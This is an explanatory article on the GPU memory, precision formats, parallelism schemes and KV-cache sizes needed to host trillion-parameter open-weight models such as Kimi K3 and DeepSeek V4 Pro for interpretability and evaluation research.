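# Hardware needed to host and run the largest open-weight models for research

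## What running a very large model for research involves

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The largest have well over a trillion parameters. On 5 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on Hugging Face, the main public host for model files. Downloading such a model is now easier than running it. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in one common number format and 1.4 terabytes in a much smaller one. Both figures far exceed the memory of any consumer graphics card.

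Most people who use these models don't need to host them, because a company runs the model and sends back text. Researchers who want to look inside the model, or test it under conditions they set themselves, need a running copy that lets them do this. How much hardware that takes depends on the model, the format of its numbers and, less obviously, what the researchers need to do with it.

### From parameters to tokens

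A parameter, or weight, is a number set during training and fixed afterwards. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, whose weights are mostly entries in large matrices. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes each layer as a pair of blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network processes each token separately and typically holds most of the parameters. Both blocks read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses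 them to pick the next token.

The values that the model computes along the way are its activations. They are different for every prompt, while the weights never change.

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token has to go through every layer. The weights therefore need to be stored where they can be read quickly. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) estimates that generating one token requires reading all 140 GB of weights, plus less than 1.4 GB of other data. Modular's *Choosing the right GPU*, a vendor's handbook, calculates the maximum speed by dividing the memory bandwidth by the bytes read per token. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 TB per second, which gives at most 24 tokens per second, though the model would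 need at least two H100s because each holds only 80 GB. The same handbook lists ordinary solid-state disks at 1 to 10 GB per second, at which rate one token would take between 14 seconds and more than two minutes.

Batching lets one pass over the weights serve many prompts at once, so an evaluation with thousands of separate questions suits the hardware much better than one long conversation.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

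A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The host must therefore store the model's total parameters, although the model uses only some of them, called the active parameters, to process each token.

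Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model, has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. Patel and Singh give it 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active parameters. From these two numbers one can work out that each expert accounts for about 5.6 billion parameters across the layers and that all tokens share the remaining 1.6 billion or so. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws the practical consequence: Mixtral needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model and the computation of a 13-billion-parameter one. (The guide's own split of the parameters adds up to 15.5 billion active, which is a slip, but the consequence stands.)

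Recent models use a much smaller share of their parameters for each token than earlier ones did. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, lists 896 experts. The router selects 16 of these for each token, and every token also uses two shared experts. Of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion are active per token, or less than 4%.

A researcher cannot simply load the 4% and leave the rest on disk, because the router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer. Each token uses one in every 56 of K3's experts in a layer, so if the router spread tokens evenly, a prompt of 256 tokens would use about 99% of them. Real routing is less even, so the true share is probably lower, but nobody can say in advance which experts a prompt will leave unused. This is why Patel and Singh require all experts to stay in memory. An MoE model reduces computation and,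 for a single conversation, memory traffic, but it does not reduce storage.

### Precision, GPU memory and nodes

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter (*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, 2026). The bytes per parameter depend on the precision format, which determines how finely each number is stored.

| Precision format | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
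|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, FP16 | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB | 5,600 GB |
| FP8 | 1 | 7 GB | 70 GB | 2,800 GB |
| INT4, MXFP4 | about 0.5 | 3.5 GB | 35 GB | 1,400 GB |

The last row is slightly too low because four-bit formats also store scale factors shared by groups of weights. Converting a model to the format in a lower row is called quantization, and it usually loses information, since a four-bit number can take only sixteen values before scaling. But a low-bit model can also be the original release rather than a reduced copy. Moonshot AI lists K3's weights as MXFP4 with quantization-aware training, meaning that training already accounted for the coarse rounding. The four-bit row therefore gives roughly the size of K3 as released.

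GPU memory, the fast memory on the accelerator itself, limits what a researcher can load. An H100 has 80 GB, its successor the H200 has 141 GB and the newer B200 has 192 GB, according to Patel and Singh. None of these can hold a model with hundreds of billions of parameters in BF16 alone, so the software splits the weights across several GPUs. In one common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's matrices, so the GPUs must exchange partial results at every layer for every token.

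The links between GPUs therefore matter almost as much as the memory. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs joined by fast links. For an H100, Modular gives 900 GB per second over Nvidia's NVLink connection, compared with 128 GB per second over a standard PCIe 5.0 link. Data moves more slowly between nodes than within one. For an eight-GPU system with 2.1 TB of memory, Nvidia lists a total of 14.4 TB per second between the GPUs and 1.6 TB per second to the network. A model slightly too large for one node is therefore much harder to run than one that just fits.

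The GPU memory in a single node has grown quickly. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) described models with hundreds of billions of parameters as too large for one node's combined GPU memory, giving the example of a 530-billion-parameter model, which needs about 1 TB in a 16-bit format. The eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs in NVIDIA's DGX B300 now have twice that much memory. Rack-sized systems such as NVIDIA's DGX GB300, which joins 72 GPUs with 20 TB in total, have even more. Few academic groups have ready access to such a system, and the models have also grown.

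### What else fills the memory

Weights are only the first of four things that must fit. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* breaks the peak memory of a running model into a sum:

$$M = M_{\text{weights}} + M_{\text{KV cache}} + M_{\text{activations}} + M_{\text{overhead}}$$

The KV cache stores the keys and values that the attention blocks have computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It grows with the length of the text and the number of texts being processed at once. Patel and Singh calculate that for a single text, the cache for Llama 3 70B takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000, compared with 140 GB for the weights.

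Working activations are the intermediate values of the computation in progress. In ordinary use they don't occupy much memory for long, because the software discards them once later steps no longer need them. The overhead is the memory that the supporting software reserves for itself, such as buffers for communication between GPUs.

vLLM, a widely used serving engine (software that runs a model fast for many requests at once), measures these quantities with a trial run. Its documentation has a small worked example: 2 GiB of weights, 2 GiB for the peak of the activations and 1 GiB for overhead, so that the model occupies 5 GiB before any KV cache. In a trillion-parameter model the weights take a far larger share. Still, a plan that counts only the weights will produce a model that loads and then runs out of memory on the first long prompt.

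### Four kinds of study

Unlike ordinary users, researchers want to know exactly which weights produced an answer, to run the same weights again next year, and often to see values that a chat service never returns. Studies vary widely in how many of these they need.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into black-box (sending questions and receiving text), grey-box (limited access to the internals) and white-box (full access, including the ability to change the internals). These levels were meant for outside evaluators of closed models, whose developers decide how much to reveal. They also apply well to open-weight models, where hardware and software limit access and no one's permission is needed.

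| Kind of study | What the running model must provide | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Generated text | Black-box |
| Evaluation using token probabilities | Probabilities or raw scores for possible next tokens | Grey-box |
| Reading activations (probes, sparse autoencoders) | Copies of activations at chosen layers and tokens | Grey-box |
| Changing activations (steering, patching) | Control over activations while the run is in progress | White-box |

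A behavioural evaluation gives the model tasks or questions and scores its text output. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Any working setup can provide this access, including a commercial service if it runs the released weights and keeps running them. Charnock and colleagues point out that a deployed model's guardrails can hide its capabilities, and that independent replication depends on stable access to the same version. A researcher with a private copy controls both the guardrails and the version.

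With token probabilities, some measurements take much less computation. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice question with a probability of 1%. A researcher who samples 100 answers has about a 37% chance of never seeing it, but could read the probability directly after a single pass through the model. The advantage shrinks for long free-form answers, since many different texts may count as the same answer. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that some providers return these probabilities, but that access to the most powerful closed models is often limited to text.

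Researchers read activations to find out what information the model holds internally, whether or not it appears in the text. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature individually. Commercial interfaces don't provide activations, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues complain, so this research needs open weights and software that can copy values out of a run. K3 has a hidden dimension of 7,168, so one vector at two bytes per number takes about 14 KB. Saving one vector from each of the 93 layers takes 1.3 MB per token, and a million tokens of text would fill about 1.3 TB, nearly as much as the model.

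A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it, so researchers also change activations and see how the output changes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give two small demonstrations with their NNsight software. In the first, they set three neurons in one layer of Llama-3-8B to a high value, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie". This is a simple form of steering, which means pushing activations in a chosen direction. The second demonstration is activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence about the city where the Colosseum stands, took the activation at the end of the word "Colosseum" from an early layer, and inserted it at the corresponding place in a sentence about the Louvre. The model then answered Rome instead of Paris, which is evidence that this activation carries the identity of the building and that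 later layers use it. Such an experiment needs software that can stop at the right layer, swap the value and let the remaining layers compute from the altered one. A serving engine optimized for fast text generation may not support this.

Some studies of a model's internals also need gradients, which measure how the output would change if each activation or weight changed slightly. Computing them requires a second pass, backwards through the model, and much more memory.

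### When a cheaper setup still counts

Because the full hardware is expensive, people look for alternatives. They can quantize the model further, which changes the weights. They can also keep the weights in slower memory (offloading) or run the experiment on someone else's machine (remote execution). These two methods can leave the weights unchanged, though the surrounding software and arithmetic may differ.

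Copies of a released model multiply quickly. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA (2026) published a pre-quantized version for its GPUs in August 2026. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts in 2.5 bits per parameter, so the 2.8-trillion-parameter model fits on a single node of eight H200s. A paper that used either copy could easily say "Kimi K3" in its title. Every later choice of hardware therefore raises the question of when a result from a cheaper setup counts as a result about the released model.

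Whether a finding from the 2.5-bit copy applies to the original model depends on the claim. If the copy solves a hard problem, the original very likely can too, since rounding the weights is unlikely to add a skill. If the copy fails, the rounding may be the cause. This asymmetry does not hold for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, where the copy might comply only because quantization damaged the refusal. Claims about internals are even harder to transfer, because the two versions can produce the same text from somewhat different activations, and a probe or steering vector made on one may work less well on the other.

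A researcher can test a cheaper setup by comparing it with a reference run, which uses the released checkpoint (the weight files that the developer published) at its released precision. Two runs of the same setup on the same inputs may differ a little, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order and round differently. This difference is the noise floor. If the cheaper setup differs from the reference by no more than the noise floor, the researcher has no reason, on that measure, to treat it as a different model. If it differs by more, the researcher has to weigh the gap against the size of the effect that the study reports. The reference run requires the hardware that the cheaper setup was meant to avoid, at least for long enough to process a sample of the inputs.

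## How many GPUs it takes to load the weights

The calculation starts from the size of the checkpoint on disk. On Hugging Face, a researcher can add up the sizes of the weight files or read the total from the index file that usually comes with them. This is more reliable than multiplying the parameter count by the nominal bytes per parameter, because many checkpoints mix formats. For the largest current models, the multiplication can give a total that is more than 10% too low.

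The researcher then adds the KV cache and the overhead, and divides by the memory that each GPU can actually offer:

$$N \ge \frac{W + C + O}{u \times G}$$

Here $N$ is the number of GPUs, $W$ the size of the weights, $C$ the size of the KV cache, $O$ the overhead, $G$ the memory of one GPU and $u$ the fraction of that memory the serving engine may fill. vLLM's launch-day recipe for Moonshot AI's K3 sets $u$ to 0.95. SGLang, another widely used serving engine, has a similar setting, but it covers only the weights and caches and leaves the rest of the GPU's memory for overhead, so including $O$ in the formula would count the overhead twice.

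The result is rarely a number of GPUs that the software can split the model across, so the last step is to round it up to one that works, usually 8, 16 or 32.

Mixing up units can cause errors when a model barely fits in memory. File sizes usually count a gigabyte as a billion bytes, while many tools report GPU memory in units of 2³⁰ bytes, which are 7% larger. A server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, each with 288 GB, has 2,304 GB of memory in decimal units but 2.1 TB in binary units, which probably explains NVIDIA's lower figure for the DGX B300.

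### Three ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism is the usual name for giving each GPU a slice of every layer. Consider a feed-forward network that multiplies a token's vector $x$ by a matrix $A$, applies a function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $B$. If the software cuts $A$ into $t$ groups of columns and $B$ into the matching groups of rows, then

$$f(xA)\,B = \sum_{i=1}^{t} f(xA_i)\,B_i$$

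Each GPU holds one pair $A_i$, $B_i$ and computes its own term independently. The GPUs then add their terms. Attention blocks also split naturally, because they consist of many parallel units called heads, and each GPU can take a share of them. The number of GPUs should therefore divide the number of heads evenly.

Combining the GPUs' partial results takes time. In a simple arrangement, the GPUs do this twice per layer, once after attention and once after the experts, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here*. K3 has 93 layers, so each generated token requires 186 exchanges, and no GPU can continue until each exchange is complete. The delay is tolerable within a node, but between nodes the exchanges can take up much of the running time.

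Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU or node a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage passes its result to the next, so data crosses the slow connection only between stages. Only one stage works on a prompt at a time, so the others sit idle unless several prompts are in progress.

Expert parallelism applies only to MoE models. Each GPU stores some of the experts whole, and the software sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and collects the results. With 16 GPUs, each one holds 56 of K3's 896 experts per layer. Some setups copy the attention layers to every GPU, which avoids communication but means each GPU needs more memory than the file size divided by the number of GPUs.

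Real setups combine these methods. On two nodes of eight B200s, SGLang's guide to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses tensor parallelism within each node and a two-stage pipeline between the nodes, at least for its low-latency setting. The best choice depends on the workload. The guide reports a test on 16 GB200s (GPUs of the B200's generation, in servers of four) with 32 prompts of about 8,000 tokens in progress. A pure pipeline processed 4,550 prompt tokens per second per GPU, compared with 1,652 for pure tensor parallelism. With fewer than about eight prompts at once, there were too few to keep the whole pipeline busy, and a mixture of tensor and expert parallelism was faster. Collecting activations from a large set of texts resembles the 32-prompt test, while following a single long conversation is closer to the case with few prompts.

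Models are usually loaded on 8, 16 or 32 GPUs for two reasons. GPUs usually come in nodes of 8, so a researcher who needs 11 will generally end up with 16. Tensor parallelism also requires the number of GPUs to divide the model's dimensions evenly, and model designers tend to choose dimensions with many factors of two. K3 has 96 attention heads and a hidden dimension of 7,168. A count of 24 divides the heads but not the hidden dimension, and the only numbers that divide both are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

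### Llama 3.1 405B

The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, take 810 GB in BF16. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so loading the weights takes 11 GPUs (810 / 80 is about 10.1, rounded up).

Eleven H100s don't work in practice, though. Vultr's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, a cloud provider's page on the model, lists 128 attention heads and 126 layers. The heads can't be divided evenly among eleven GPUs, which rules out an even tensor split. A pipeline can split the layers unevenly, but five of the GPUs would have to hold 12 layers each. At about 6.4 GB per layer, that is 77 GB, which leaves about 3 GB for the KV cache and everything else. A pipeline of fourteen GPUs would leave more room, with nine layers and 58 GB on each, but servers come with eight GPUs, so the researcher would have to pay for sixteen.

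Sixteen H100s hold about 51 GB of weights each, leaving 29 GB free per GPU, but the model then spans two nodes and the GPUs must communicate over the slower connection between them. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, so the model fits in one node, with each GPU using 101 GB of its 141 GB for weights.

In FP8 the weights take up 405 GB. They need at least six H100s, but 128 is again not divisible by six, so in practice they need eight. Each GPU then holds 51 GB, the same as in the sixteen-GPU BF16 setup. FP8 therefore halves the number of GPUs and also removes the need for a connection between nodes, which may matter as much as the saving in GPUs.

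Vultr's launch command runs Meta's standard checkpoint on eight B200s, but includes an option that converts the weights to FP8. Eight B200s could run the original BF16 weights, since they have 1,536 GB of memory, nearly twice what those weights need. A researcher who copied the command without noticing this option would be studying a quantized model.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek released it mostly in FP8, so the weights take about 671 GB. A node of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which is 31 GB too little even before allocating a KV cache. The model therefore needs a second H100 node, which will be mostly empty. It fits easily on eight H200s, with 84 GB of weights and 57 GB of free memory on each GPU.

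Some research software cannot compute with FP8 weights, so its users may convert the model to BF16. The BF16 copy takes about 1,342 GB, more than the 1,280 GB that sixteen H100s provide. The next practical step is 24 H100s in a three-node pipeline, or 32 if the software only supports tensor parallelism. Sixteen H200s would also be enough. Eight B200s can hold the weights at 168 GB per GPU, but this leaves at most 24 GB on each for everything else, enough for little more than short texts.

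Converting the weights from FP8 to BF16 doubles the memory they need but adds no information, since the BF16 numbers come from the FP8 ones. The only reason to convert is to run the model on software that can't read FP8. Before renting three or four nodes, a researcher should check whether newer software can read the released format.

### How Kimi K3 misses a B200 node by 25 GB

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of why the size of the actual files matters. At half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1,400 GB. By that estimate, it would fit on eight B200s, which have 1,536 GB in total, with 136 GB to spare.

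The actual Kimi K3 checkpoint is 1,561 GB. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives 1,560.94 GB in 96 files, and Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) gives a rounded 1.56 TB. Both companies rent out GPUs. Eight B200s together have 25 GB too little memory to hold the checkpoint, or about 100 GB too little if the engine may use only 95% of each GPU's memory. According to Spheron, loading gets most of the way before running out of memory.

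Figures from Moonshot AI's model card account for nearly the whole difference, if each expert consists of the three matrices of a typical gated network. With the card's widths of 3,584 and 3,072, each expert has about 33 million parameters. There are 896 experts in each of 92 layers (the remaining layer is dense), which gives 2.72 trillion parameters in total for the experts. MXFP4 stores four bits per number plus one eight-bit scale for every 32 numbers, or 4.25 bits on average, so the experts take about 1,446 GB.

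The rest of the model is small but stored more precisely. A token's 16 chosen experts account for about 49 billion of its 104 billion active parameters, which leaves 55 billion in the parts that every token uses. At two bytes each, these take another 111 GB, bringing the total to 1,557 GB, within 0.3% of the actual size. The scale factors take about 85 GB, slightly more than half of the 161 GB gap, and most of the rest comes from the 2% of parameters stored at two bytes each.

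The table compares the arithmetic with the number of GPUs in SGLang's guide.

| GPU | Memory per GPU | GPUs needed for K3's weights alone | GPUs in SGLang's guide | Weights per GPU if split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 | 49 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 | 98 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 | 98 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 | 195 GB |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 | 195 GB |

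In the B200 row, the weights exceed the memory of 8 GPUs by 25 GB, so loading them takes 16 GPUs. More than 1,500 GB of the memory in the 16-GPU setup holds no weights.

On a B300 node, the weights nominally leave 743 GB free, but vLLM writes that the model "can barely fit" there. Its article is mainly about services with many simultaneous users, whose caches would quickly fill the remaining space. A researcher with a few thousand short prompts needs much less cache space and can process fewer prompts at a time.

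The H100s have less memory to spare than the table suggests. Dividing the file size by the number of GPUs gives 49 GB per GPU, but Spheron reports that 59.6 GB was occupied after loading, so the estimate was about a fifth too low. The higher usage left only 3.6 GB for the KV cache and 3.4 GB for a second kind of context memory that K3 uses. Spheron says the excess arises because every GPU keeps a full copy of the attention layers and embeddings. This can hardly be literally true, because those parts alone would probably take more than 80 GB. Partial copies and the software's working buffers are a more plausible explanation.

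The older H100 and H200 cannot multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, so the software expands each weight to 16 bits just before using it. Each weight still occupies only four bits in memory, but the extra work makes the model slow. Spheron cites 5.8 tokens per second for a single conversation on 32 H100s. vLLM measured 118 tokens per second, without its additional speed-up methods, on 16 GB300s, the counterpart of the B300 used in four-GPU servers. According to SGLang's guide, the newer GPUs also use 8-bit activations in the experts, while the older ones use 16-bit activations, so two researchers running the same weight files on older and newer GPUs may compute slightly different activations.

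### The largest current releases

Some large models are less demanding than K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its experts use a four-bit format, and vLLM's recipe for the model, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, runs it on a single node of eight H200s. A quantized version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four B200s or B300s, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amazon released its first model of this size, Ergo, in December 2026, but eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists only its file sizes in three precision formats, not GPU counts.

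| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | File size | Smallest documented setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,561 GB | 8 B300, GB300 or MI355X |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | about 1,560 GB (Spheron) | 8 B300 (Spheron) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 893 GB; preview version 865 GB | 8 H200 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 626 GB in MXFP4; 1,170 GB in MXFP8; 2,220 GB in BF16 | None; by arithmetic, 4 B200 or 8 H200 for MXFP4 |
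| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | About 530 GB at four bits, by arithmetic | 4 B200 or B300, quantized version |

Ergo uses more parameters per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its smallest version needs about 30% less memory because storage depends on the total number of parameters, not the number used per token.

The evidence for K3.1 Pro is thinner than for K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms the parameter counts, which are the same as K3's. vLLM announced support for the model on the day of its release, with a new form of sparse attention. The file size and the GPU count both come from Spheron, which rents out GPUs and so benefits when people run large models. It does give specifics, reporting that K3.1 Pro ran on one node of eight B300s with eight-way tensor parallelism, but started only after the operators capped simultaneous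 texts at 256. The Chinese press gave a size of 1.4 TB, which is exactly half a byte per parameter, so it was probably calculated from the parameter count rather than measured. It is safer to plan for 1.56 TB and check the file listing.

vLLM's recipe for DeepSeek V4 Pro contains three different sizes. The preview checkpoint is about 865 GB. The official version from August is about 893 GB because it includes a small additional network that guesses several tokens ahead to speed up generation. Further down, the same page mentions a checkpoint of about 960 GB that doesn't fit on a four-GPU GB200 server.

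The 960 GB figure for V4 Pro is probably an old estimate, since it equals 1.6 trillion parameters at half a byte each, plus 20%. The 1,680 GB minimum in vLLM's launch-day recipe for K3 follows the same formula and, according to the recipe, was estimated before Moonshot AI published the weights. At 4.25 bits per parameter, V4 Pro would take 850 GB, close to the preview's 865 GB. Adding 20% is reasonable for planning before a release, but the result is not the actual file size.

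In this case the discrepancy affects how much memory remains but not how many GPUs are needed. A four-GPU GB200 server has less than 800 GB, too little for any of the three sizes, and eight H200s have 1,128 GB, enough for all of them. With 893 GB of weights split evenly, each H200 has about 29 GB left, compared with 21 GB if the weights took 960 GB. The recipe's recommended H200 setup leaves even less because it copies the non-expert layers to every GPU, and it limits texts to 800,000 tokens to leave room for the cache.

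By arithmetic, four B300s could also hold V4 Pro, at 223 GB per GPU, but the recipe recommends eight. A documented minimum is often the smallest setup someone thought worth testing, and recipe writers mostly care about speed.

#### Estimating a count for Ergo and Mistral Large 4

Ergo is so new that researchers have to calculate its GPU requirements themselves, and its file sizes are close to several memory limits. The MXFP4 version takes 626 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which leaves less than 2 GB per GPU, too little in practice. Four B200s would each use 157 GB of their 192 GB, and eight H200s would have plenty of room.

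The MXFP8 version takes 1,170 GB, which is 42 GB more than eight H200s hold, so it needs eight B200s or a second H200 node. The BF16 version takes 2,220 GB. A node of eight B300s has 2,304 GB, but if the engine is limited to 95% of that, only 2,189 GB is available and the model doesn't load. Raising the limit might let it load with almost no cache, but sixteen B200s would be safer. All these estimates assume that the software supports the model and that the model's dimensions are divisible by four, eight or sixteen.

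The reported setup for Mistral Large 4 is four B200s, which have 768 GB in total, so the one-trillion-parameter model can fit only if it uses fewer than 6.2 bits per parameter on average. The quantized version must therefore be close to four bits. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recipe also uses four B300s for a four-bit version of an earlier one-trillion-parameter model. The reported setup is plausible for the quantized version, but a BF16 copy, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 2,000 GB and need at least eight B300s.

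The K2.6 recipe also gives a memory requirement that can mislead. It lists eight H200s "or equivalent aggregate VRAM (~640 GB)", where VRAM means GPU memory, but eight H200s have 1,128 GB. Eight H100s have exactly 640 GB, though the recipe doesn't list that setup as tested. When a recipe gives both a tested machine and a memory figure, the machine is the better guide.

### When the documented minimums disagree

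Published setups for Moonshot AI's K3 on H200s range from 16 GPUs to 32. SGLang's guide and vLLM's launch-day recipe both use 16. NVIDIA's guide uses 32, with eight-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages. vLLM's current recipe, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires at least eight GB300s or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X, and its prerequisites do not mention the H200.

A user's report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page helps explain the difference. The user tried to run K3 on two nodes of eight H200s each in July 2026, shortly after the release. Divided evenly, the weights should have taken up 98 GB on each GPU. With vLLM's special version for K3, they took up 130.2 GB, which left room for texts of at most about 22,000 tokens. Doubling the number of GPUs to 32 only reduced the weights on each GPU to 127.3 GB.

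The user suspected that the software was copying a large part of the model to every GPU instead of splitting it. Copying can't be the full explanation, because a copied part large enough to produce 130 GB per GPU on 16 GPUs would have left about 83 GB per GPU on 32. The loader may also have padded or repacked the weights inefficiently. An arrangement with eight-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages reduced the weights to 47 GB per GPU, but it crashed before generating text. NVIDIA's guide uses the same arrangement, so a later version of the software has presumably fixed the crash.

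SGLang loaded the same files on the same 16 GPUs, putting 102.75 GB of weights on each, close to the expected value. It started in 13 minutes, including 11 to load the weights, and generated 16.8 tokens per second for a single request. The cache had room for about 309,000 tokens in total, less than a third of K3's maximum context. K3 therefore fits on 16 H200s, but whether it runs depends on the software and its version.

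Labels such as "verified" were a poor guide here. vLLM's launch-day data marked the H200 as verified, but the recipe enabled an option that, according to the user, fails with an error on any H200 because it requires a newer GPU. SGLang's H200 setup worked, although its guide still listed it as unfinished. One user's experience in the first days after a release is not strong evidence about the software months later, but it is a good reason to run a one-hour test before reserving GPUs for a month.

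Loading a model can also take more memory than running it. In the user's test, one fast loading method temporarily used about 33 GB per GPU beyond the weights, and the GPUs ran out of memory before the model finished loading. If a model should fit but fails while loading, a slower loading method is worth trying before adding hardware.

The most reliable way to plan a study is to add up the file sizes, divide by the memory per GPU, and then look for a current recipe that names the exact checkpoint, GPU and software version. Guides from rental companies are useful for finding problems, such as the 25 GB memory shortfall when loading K3 on B200s, but their numbers need checking against the file listing. Production recommendations can far exceed what a study needs. Spheron quotes Moonshot AI as advising 64 or more accelerators for K3, eight times the smallest setup that works.

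Even a good recipe mainly shows that the model loads and answers. SGLang marks only two K3 setups as verified, both on eight B300s, and "verified" here refers to speed measurements. Its guide warns that nobody has remeasured accuracy on the final weights for any setup, including these two, and tells users to do so themselves.

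## Memory for long contexts and long reasoning traces

A model that loads and answers a short question can still run out of memory on a long one, because every token adds to the KV cache. Reasoning models can generate many tokens before they answer, and NVIDIA lists a maximum output of 384K tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The size of the cache depends far more on the design of the attention layers than on the size of the model.

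### Cache size per token

An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and uses the matches to decide how much of each earlier token's value to take in. In the original transformer, every head has its own keys and values. Llama models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for a single token is

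$$B = 2 \times L \times n_{kv} \times d \times w$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $d$ the dimension of each head and $w$ the bytes per number. The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. In BF16, its key-value cache takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.52 MB, per token. The cache for one text of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes 68 GB, which is most of an H100's memory. If each of the 128 query heads had its own keys and values, the cache for the same text would take 1,082 GB, more than the model's weights.

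Estimates of KV cache memory are often too high because they use the number of query heads instead of key-value heads. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that, for Llama-3-70B, this mistake raises the estimate for a text of 128,000 tokens from 42 GB to 336 GB.

For DeepSeek-V3, the same mistake makes the answer 57 times too large. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token in each layer, using a projection that DeepSeek trained with the rest of the model. The cache holds only this vector, which serves for both keys and values, so the factor of 2 does not apply. The vector has 576 numbers of two bytes each, so each layer stores 1,152 bytes per token. The 61 layers store 70,272 bytes per token, and a text of 131,072 tokens takes 9.2 GB.

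Both results match DeepSeek's figures. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 516.096 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70.272 KB for DeepSeek-V3.

### Compressed, sparse and linear attention

DeepSeek V4 also saves memory by storing one entry for several tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on the model, about half the layers store one entry for every 4 tokens, and the other half store one for every 128. Each entry is a learned weighted average of the tokens it covers. The layers also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, which takes a few megabytes per text, regardless of the text's length.

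The layers with lighter compression also use sparse attention. A small scoring network, the indexer, picks 1,024 entries for each new token to attend to. This saves computation and memory traffic but not storage, because the indexer may pick any entry for a later token.

The dimensions in the paper are enough to estimate the size of V4 Pro's cache. Each entry has 512 numbers, 64 in BF16 and the rest in FP8, so it takes 576 bytes. This comes to 144 bytes per token in a lightly compressed layer, plus about 16 for the indexer's keys, and 4.5 bytes per token in a heavily compressed layer. With about 30 layers of each kind, the total is roughly 5 KB per token, a hundredth of Llama's. DeepSeek's own figure, about 2% of the cache of a common grouped-query design, also comes to 5 KB per token for 61 layers.

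In the newer and smaller V4.1-Flash, most layers reuse the cache of an earlier layer. Its 40 layers together store only 2.5 entries per token, and each entry takes 288 bytes in a four-bit format plus 68 bytes for the indexer. The total is 890 bytes per token, which matches the figure that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports.

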